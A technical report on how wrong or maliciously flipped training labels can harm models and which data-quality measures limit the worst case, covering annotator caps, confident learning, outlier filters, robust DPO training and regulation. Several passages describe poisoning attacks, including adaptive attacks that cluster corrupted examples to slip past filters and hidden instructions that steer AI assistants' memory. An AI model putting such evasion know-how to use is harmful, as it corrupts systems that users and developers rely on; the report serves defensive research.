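These results go out of date when either the model or the annotators change. A new model has different certified radii even if the labels stay the same, and the budgets change if the provider replaces 20 of its annotators with a language model.

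### Limiting what one annotator can do

As an illustration, not a recommendation, suppose that 100 annotators split 50,000 images equally and label 500 each. Suppose also that the median certified radius is 219, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues found for a vote among 10 classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

One annotator who gets every label wrong makes 500 flips, which is more than 219. For at least half of the correctly classified test images, the certificates therefore don't cover even one such annotator. Many of those predictions might not change, because the annotator's 500 images may not include the ones that affect them most, but the developer has no proof of this.

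Suppose the developer lets each annotator label at most 200 images. The work then needs at least 50,000/200 = 250 annotators. One bad annotator can't change any prediction with a certified radius of 200 or more. Since the median radius is 219, at least half of the correctly classified test images are protected. Predictions with a smaller radius have no such guarantee.

The same calculation works for several bad annotators. If the developer wants to tolerate $c$ of them at a certified radius of $R$, each can set at most $R/c$ labels, so the number of annotators needed for $N$ labels is at least

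$$\frac{cN}{R}$$

For a radius of 219, the developer needs at least 229 annotators to guard against one bad annotator. If two might work together, each annotator can set at most 109 labels, and the developer needs 459 annotators. The number of annotators needed therefore rises quickly with the number who might collude. A cap per account is weaker than a cap per person, since one person may hold several accounts.

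The certificate shows that the prediction would have been the same if the bad annotator had labelled everything correctly. It doesn't cover the other annotators' ordinary mistakes, which are present in both cases. If CIFAR-10's training labels have the 0.54% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in its test set, about 270 of them are wrong. That is more than 219, so even with no malicious annotator, the developer couldn't prove for half of the images that perfect labels would have led to the same prediction.

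The cap also doesn't limit shared mistakes. If one agency gives all 250 annotators the same faulty guideline, the budget is the number of labels that the guideline affects.

### When one program sets the labels

Capping the number of labels each labeller assigns is of little use when a program does the labelling. Copies of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so dividing 50,000 labels among 250 copies is hardly safer than having one copy assign them all.

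Suppose the 50,000 images belong to 100 equally common categories and 3% of the labels, or 1,500, are wrong. If many people make unrelated mistakes, each category of 500 images has about 15 wrong labels, which a model can usually tolerate. But if a program assigns the labels, a systematic error could make every label in three categories wrong, which is also 1,500 mistakes. The overall error rate is 3% in both cases, but the program's mistakes are concentrated much as an attacker's would be.

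Developers often use language models instead of people to judge which of two answers is better, but these models have consistent preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly these judgements depend on superficial features of an answer. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. Mistakes of this kind all push a model trained on them in the same direction, so they add up.

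OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild accident of this sort. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in answers from ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. OpenAI traced the increase to a single reward signal, an automated score meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The effect was like that of an annotator who favoured such answers, but the signal scored far more answers than any annotator could.

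The habit spread beyond the answers the score applied to. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI then found many such words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's answers become training data and reinforce the habit.

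The goblin habit is harmless, but a preference for overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way. OpenAI also notes that the habit developed subtly, without the sudden drop in a test score that reveals many other faults.

A developer who uses automated labellers should record which training examples earlier models wrote or scored. The budget of wrong labels for each labeller is at least the number of labels it assigns in the largest category it could mislabel. Later training examples that repeat the mistake should count towards the same budget.

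### Are worst cases too improbable to plan for?

Many practitioners doubt that anyone will attack their training data. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey, sorted practitioners' replies into categories that included "doubting attacker" and "other threat more likely". By contrast, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. These opinions are not good evidence of how often attacks happen.

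There is better evidence that published attacks assume too much access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) conclude that researchers are often "too generous with the attacker". They surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data and only 6.6% said the data were public. By contrast, 13 of 16 research papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more.

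This criticism is a good reason not to plan for an outsider who controls a fifth of the labels. It applies much less to budgets of a few hundred labels, and Grosse and colleagues themselves ask for more research on small amounts of corruption. Their question about access also concerned outsiders, not the employees and annotators who assign labels as part of their work. Closed training data can still come from public sources. About 17% of respondents with closed training data had taken more than half of it from such sources.

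Some people clearly want to influence AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes online campaigns to feed misleading material to AI companies, partly in protest at the companies' use of artists' and authors' work, though it points out that AI companies filter their data. Microsoft found 31 companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that AI assistants would recommend their products, but these buttons affect an assistant's memory, not its training labels. Neither example includes an estimate of how many labels anyone could change.

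A developer deciding what to spend needs to know how likely the worst case is as well as how severe. Grosse and colleagues observe that a defence makes sense only if it costs less than the harm from an attack, weighted by the attack's likelihood. Suppose a failure would cost a bank £2 million, and a measure that prevents it costs £10,000 a year. The measure is worth buying if the yearly probability of the failure is above 0.5%. The objection may therefore be right about a particular defence, but the bank can't calculate this threshold without first estimating how severe the failure would be.

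People also tend to underestimate the likelihood because they assume that errors are independent. In the simple spam filter that gives each sender's messages their majority label, 16 wrong labels out of 30 reverse the answer for a charity's newsletters. If each label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the probability of 16 or more errors is about 4 in 10¹⁷, which is small enough to ignore. Suppose instead that one annotator labels all 30 newsletters, and there is a 3% chance that this person has misread the guidelines and marks every newsletter as spam. Each label still has a 3% chance of being wrong, but the probability of a reversed answer rises to 3%.

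Most real errors probably lie between these extremes. An annotator who misreads a guideline may still get some newsletters right, and other people may label a few of the 30. But a small chance of a shared mistake matters far more here than the average error rate. The developer can estimate that chance from how often guidelines have caused confusion before, or how often an automated labeller has failed on a whole category.

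An average-case estimate is a better guide than a worst-case one when many people label independently and no one sets more than a few labels in any group. It is also better for predicting how well a system will normally perform, or for deciding whether to pay for more data or more careful labelling. If wrong answers do little harm and are easy to correct, as in film recommendations, the worst case may not be worth the effort of calculating. If one program sets all 50,000 labels in a dataset, the worst case is that every label is wrong, so the developer would learn more from checking a few hundred labels in each category.

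## Which data-quality measures limit the worst case?

Developers can limit the worst case most reliably by controlling who sets which labels and by testing the model on particular groups of inputs. Automated cleaning removes many ordinary errors, but it usually treats the most common label among similar examples as correct, so it fails where most of those labels are wrong. One correction for random errors makes deliberately chosen errors more harmful. Developers therefore need to assess both how many ordinary errors a measure removes and how much damage wrong labels could still do.

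### Asking several people for the same label

Suppose there are two classes, each annotator mislabels 5% of messages, and the mistakes are independent. If three people label each message and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of this is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

or 0.725%, so the vote removes about six out of seven ordinary errors. It also costs less than three times as much. Two people can label each message first, with a third stepping in only when they disagree, which happens for 9.5% of messages. The outcome is the same, with an average of about 2.1 labels per message.

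When three annotators label each message and the majority decides, a single bad annotator can't determine any label alone. Suppose 40 annotators share 40,000 messages equally. With one label per message, an annotator who gets everything wrong produces 1,000 wrong labels. With three, the same annotator votes on 3,000 messages, but the final label is wrong only when at least one of the other two voters also makes a mistake. This happens 9.75% of the time if each of them errs independently on 5% of messages. The result is about 290 wrong labels, and the bad annotator has little control over which messages they affect.

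Collusion weakens this protection, so random assignment matters as much as the extra votes. If software assigns the messages at random, two colluding annotators will both vote on about 154 of the 40,000 messages and decide those labels outright. They will also win some other votes when an honest annotator makes a mistake. But if annotators can pick their own tasks, the pair could choose the same 3,000 messages and control all of those labels, compared with 2,000 without repeated labelling.

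A shared misunderstanding reduces both benefits. Suppose the guidelines mislead everyone about 2% of messages, and independent mistakes bring each annotator's total error rate to 5%, as before. The majority is then wrong for about 2.3% of messages instead of 0.7%. If the misleading guideline is about receipts, every annotator will mislabel them in the same way, and their agreement will make those labels look especially reliable.

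Clear class definitions help more in this case than extra votes. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. The collection's creators had not published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, about three times the overall rate.

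### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed an automatic check that takes little compute. For each training example, a program finds the $k$ most similar examples and the most common label among them. If at least a set fraction $\eta$ of these neighbours have that label, the program assigns it to the example. The method assumes that damaging flips often hit clear-cut examples, whose labels then differ from those of their neighbours.

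The check worked well against the greedy search in the same paper. With 20 of 100 labels flipped, it brought the error back to about its original level for tumours and spam, and close to it for handwritten digits. When no labels were wrong, it raised the error slightly, probably because it relabelled some genuine examples near the boundary. The researchers chose $k$ using 100 extra examples that the attacker couldn't alter, so the method depends on a small trusted dataset.

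The check did worse in later tests. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, applied it to 50,000 film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, a support vector machine was 85.8% accurate without the check and 70.6% accurate with it. On an artificial dataset with no wrong labels, the check lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1%.

In the worst case, the method adds errors. Suppose a charity has 30 newsletters, all similar to one another, and the program checks each label by a vote of the other 29, with a threshold of $\eta = 0.5$. If an attacker flips 14 labels, the program restores them all. If the attacker flips 16, every newsletter has mostly wrongly labelled neighbours, so the program keeps the 16 wrong labels and changes the 14 right ones, leaving all 30 wrong. A higher threshold would stop the program from changing the right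 labels, but it would also leave many more ordinary errors in place.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that compares labels with a model's own probabilities. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find the suspicious labels in their check of ten well-known datasets. The developer splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a label it has learned from. For each class $j$, the program then calculates the average probability of that class among the $n_j$ examples that carry its label:

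$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\, y_i = j} p_i(j)$$

Here $p_i(j)$ is the model's probability that example $i$ belongs to class $j$. If an example has a different label but its probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$, the program flags it as a likely member of class $j$. Suppose messages labelled "spam" have an average spam probability of 90%. The program will flag a message labelled "not spam" if its spam probability is 93%, but not if it is 70%. Each class has its own threshold because models are more confident about some classes than others. By counting the flagged examples, the program can also estimate how often annotators mistake each class for another.

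On image datasets, this finds most ordinary errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on several versions of CIFAR-10 with human or artificial mistakes. Between 92% and 97% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the estimated error rates were between 70% and 101% of the true ones. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 41.3% wrong labels, the estimate was 34.7%. The method needed four extra training runs. An audit that examines only the finished model needs less computation and was about as precise on CIFAR-10, but it estimated an error rate of 19.2% on CIFAR-100.

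Confident learning will probably do worse when the mistakes follow a pattern that models can learn, as many in the scanned documents seem to. According to Larson and Leach, the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the collection's test labels. If about 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce the wrong label for at least 9% of the documents. A model that has learned a mistake gives the wrong label a high probability, so confident learning has no reason to flag it.

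An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose. If the attacker flips 16 of the charity's 30 labels, a model trained on most of the newsletters will probably call them all spam, and the program will flag the 14 correct labels. If the program also corrects flagged labels automatically, all 30 will then be wrong. A person who read the flagged messages would notice that something was wrong, so a person should review flagged labels before they are changed, especially when many of them fall in one group.

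### Deleting unusual examples

Other cleaning methods delete examples that look unusual for their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimated the most damage an attacker could do despite such a filter. In their setting, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ corrupted examples to $n$ clean ones. The developer deletes every example that lies too far from the centre of its class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

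Let $F$ be the set of all possible examples that would pass the filter, and let $\ell$ be the loss. For any choice of weights $w$, the worst-case loss after training is approximately at most

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y)$$

The sum is the average loss on the clean data. The other term is the loss added if the attacker uses the whole budget on copies of the worst example that the filter lets through. Suppose a set of weights has an average clean loss of 0.05, and the worst example that passes has a loss of 3. With 3% of added data, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14. A program searches for the weights that minimize this bound, and the worst examples it finds along the way form a candidate attack. If that attack causes a loss close to the bound, the bound isn't too pessimistic.

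The bound is approximate because it assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new inputs, and that the filter doesn't delete clean examples that matter for training the model.

The researchers first tried an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. On two image tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 and distinguishing dogs from fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even when it added 30% more data. The upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and adding 3% more data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain thousands of words that have little to do with the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that still looks normal.

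A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already be corrupted. With up to 5% added data, Steinhardt and colleagues could show that both image tasks were resistant. With 30%, the attacker could move the estimated centres far enough to let worse examples through, and the error on the digits rose to 40%, compared with less than 7% under the ideal filter.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the defence they face, have since defeated the filters in common use. In later experiments, attackers added 3% corrupted data against filters based on class centres, nearest neighbours, training loss and broad patterns in the data. They raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The same filters had stopped every earlier attack tested, because those attacks were not designed to evade them.

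One trick was to put many corrupted examples in almost the same place. Each of them then has close neighbours, so a filter for isolated points misses them. Fitting a whole cluster also reduces the total training loss more than fitting one stray point, so the corrupted examples end up with a low loss. Defending with stronger penalties on complicated models sometimes increased the damage, because the penalties stopped the model from fitting the few corrupted examples separately from the rest.

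These results all concern added examples. An attacker who can only flip labels has fewer options. A clear-cut example with a flipped label lies far from the centre of its new class, where a filter can catch it, and the attacker can't create new clusters. But many datasets already contain clusters. Larson and Leach found that about 35% of the test documents in their collection had a near-duplicate in the training set. An attacker could flip the labels of a group of near-identical documents, which would then support one another as the added examples did.

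### Training that expects wrong labels

Adversarial training exposes the model to harmful label flips so that it depends less on any single label. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach built such a method, FLORAL, for support vector machines. In each round, FLORAL picks the examples that most influence the classifier's boundary, flips the labels of a random half of them, and updates the classifier by one step.

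The researchers also applied FLORAL to lists of features that RoBERTa, a language model, extracted from the film reviews. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews.

| Training labels flipped | RoBERTa alone | Ordinary support vector machine on RoBERTa's features | FLORAL on RoBERTa's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
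| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

An ordinary support vector machine achieves nearly all of the improvement over RoBERTa alone that Bal and colleagues emphasise, which is nine percentage points when 40% of the labels are wrong. Adversarial training adds only about half a point at 40% and nothing at 10%. It helped more on the artificial dataset, where it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 86.5% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 95.7% to 96.6% with 5%. It barely reduced accuracy on clean data in either case. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may work less well against other attacks, and they didn't test it against an attack designed specifically to defeat FLORAL.

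For language models, Yang, Xu and Lai changed direct preference optimisation (DPO) to withstand up to $K$ flipped preference labels. In their log-linear model, the developer can calculate how far flipping each label would shift the gradient, without knowing whether anyone has flipped it. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs whose flips would cause the largest shifts. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can also include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

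The table gives their results for 160,000 preference pairs. Each result is the KL divergence from a model trained with ordinary DPO on correct labels, so lower is better. For the column without wrong labels, they set the assumed budget to zero.

| Training method | No wrong labels | 30% flipped at random | 30% flipped, largest shifts | 30% flipped towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
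| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random noise is the clearest case of a measure that helps with ordinary errors and backfires in the worst case. It was by far the best method for random flips but nearly quadrupled the damage from the targeted attack. A little algebra explains why. Let $z$ be the difference in score between the recorded winner and the loser, and let $\epsilon$ be the assumed share of random flips. The corrected loss is

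$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

In ordinary DPO, a flip adds $z$ to the loss. With the correction, it adds $z/(1-2\epsilon)$, which is $2.5z$ when $\epsilon$ is 30%. The correction can amplify every label because random flips mostly cancel out, but it amplifies deliberately chosen flips by the same factor.

Trim-K almost eliminated the damage when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The targeted attack chose pairs by direction as well as size, and only 42% of its flips were among the deleted pairs. Against this attack, trimming alone was slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty worked much better, but the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement.

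The defences also change the model when the labels are right. If the developer wrongly assumes that 30% may be flipped, Trim-K deletes 48,000 good pairs and the divergence rises from zero to 0.018. The penalty adds 0.069 even when nothing is trimmed. The paper doesn't report how these changes affect the quality of the answers. In smaller experiments on three datasets, with 5% of the labels flipped, the versions with a penalty moved the model two to three times as far from the clean one as the attack did without a defence. If only a few labels can be flipped, the defence may therefore do more harm than the attack.

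Yang, Xu and Lai also prove a limit on how far any $K$ flips can shift the average gradient after trimming, provided $K$ is at least the true number of flips. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and $K$ is 100. The 100 largest possible shifts average 1.5, and the next largest is 0.5. With ordinary DPO, which doesn't trim, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 1.5/10,000 = 0.015. The paper's general formula for Trim-K gives a limit of about 0.025, because it also counts the good information that trimming may delete. This limit is never smaller than the one for ordinary DPO, so it doesn't prove that trimming improves the worst case.

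### Reviewing the labels with the most influence

A developer could have people check those 100 pairs instead of deleting them. If the checks are correct, the developer loses no good information, and an attacker has to use the remaining pairs. A hundred flips could then shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.005, a third of the undefended limit.

The same idea works for single predictions. Suppose six labels contribute 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 towards a correct answer, and flipping a label reverses its contribution. The total is 15, and flipping the two largest lowers it to −3, which changes the answer. If a reviewer confirms those two labels, flipping the other four can lower the total only to 3, so the answer stays correct even if all four are wrong. Confirming the two smallest instead would not protect the prediction, because flipping the two largest would still change the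 answer.

For models without such simple sums, reviewers can rank examples by estimated influence. This doesn't reliably detect ordinary errors, but it shows where an error would matter. Checking those labels reduces the possible damage even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The gain depends on the reviewer being independent of the original labeller, since someone who has read the same faulty guideline will confirm the same mistake.

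### Provenance records and trusted tests

A provenance record shows who or what assigned each label, when, and under which version of the guidelines. The record doesn't remove any errors by itself, but when someone discovers a mistake, the developer can use it to find all the other labels from that source without searching the whole dataset.

A developer can also use the record to test the sources. A company with 40 annotators could train 40 spam filters, leaving out one person's labels each time, and look for groups of messages on which one filter differs from the others. If one annotator flipped 16 of the charity's 30 labels, the filter trained without that person's work would learn from the 14 correct ones and classify the newsletters properly. The test can fail if two annotators make the same mistake, because leaving out one person's labels still leaves the other's errors in the training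 data. Retraining a large language model for each source would also be far too expensive.

A trusted test set, which careful people have labelled separately from the training data, can reveal a failure whatever its cause. If the same process labels both sets, the test labels share the training labels' mistakes. On the scanned documents, for example, a model could score 98.8% even though about a tenth of the labels were wrong.

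The test set also needs examples from rare groups. If the charity sends 0.03% of all messages, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none of its newsletters. If ten of its newsletters are deliberately included, a filter that gets at least half of the charity's newsletters wrong has a more than 99.9% chance of misclassifying at least one of the ten.

Such a test limits the harm by stopping a bad model before release. It does not correct the training labels, and it covers only the groups that someone thought to include. It is nearly useless against a backdoor, because the developer would have to guess the trigger to test for it.

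### What official texts ask for

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI 100-2*, an updated guide to attacks on machine learning. It covers data poisoning, including label flips, and describes defences such as data cleaning and robust training. The guide is voluntary and mainly provides a common vocabulary, so it doesn't set a pass mark for any test.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the guidance advises organisations to verify where data come from as they collect them and to run quality controls. This is sound advice for provenance, but it doesn't cover how much harm the remaining errors could do.

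The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and to make the datasets as free of errors as possible for their intended purpose. Article 15(5) requires the systems to resist tampering and, where appropriate, to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

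None of these texts requires a worst-case test. A developer could satisfy the wording of Article 10 with a low average error rate, even if all the errors fell on one small group. Article 15(5) comes closer because it covers deliberate corruption, but it sets no minimum number of wrong labels that a system must withstand. A regulator might accept a search for damaging label flips as evidence of resilience.

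### What to do first

The evidence favours starting with provenance records and a trusted test set that includes every group for which a model failure would be serious. Both work with any model, including language models that no certificate covers, and cost little compared with training.

The next priority is independent labelling for those same groups. Two randomly assigned people should label each example, and a third should settle disagreements. Limiting how many labels each annotator can set also reduces the harm a single bad annotator can do. If one language model does the labelling, a person should provide the second label, because another copy of the model would probably repeat its mistakes.

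Any remaining review time should go first to the most influential labels in the important groups, then to those that confident learning flags. A developer who mainly wants better average accuracy should reverse this order, because confident learning finds ordinary errors much more efficiently.

Filters and robust training rank last because their benefits were small or uncertain when only a few labels were wrong, and some increased the damage from deliberately chosen errors. A developer should adopt one only if it gives better results on the trusted test set than ordinary training does, both with the training labels as they are and with the most damaging flips a search can find. For a small classifier that needs a guarantee, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data is a better choice, because its proven guarantee holds even against attackers who know exactly how the defence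 works.
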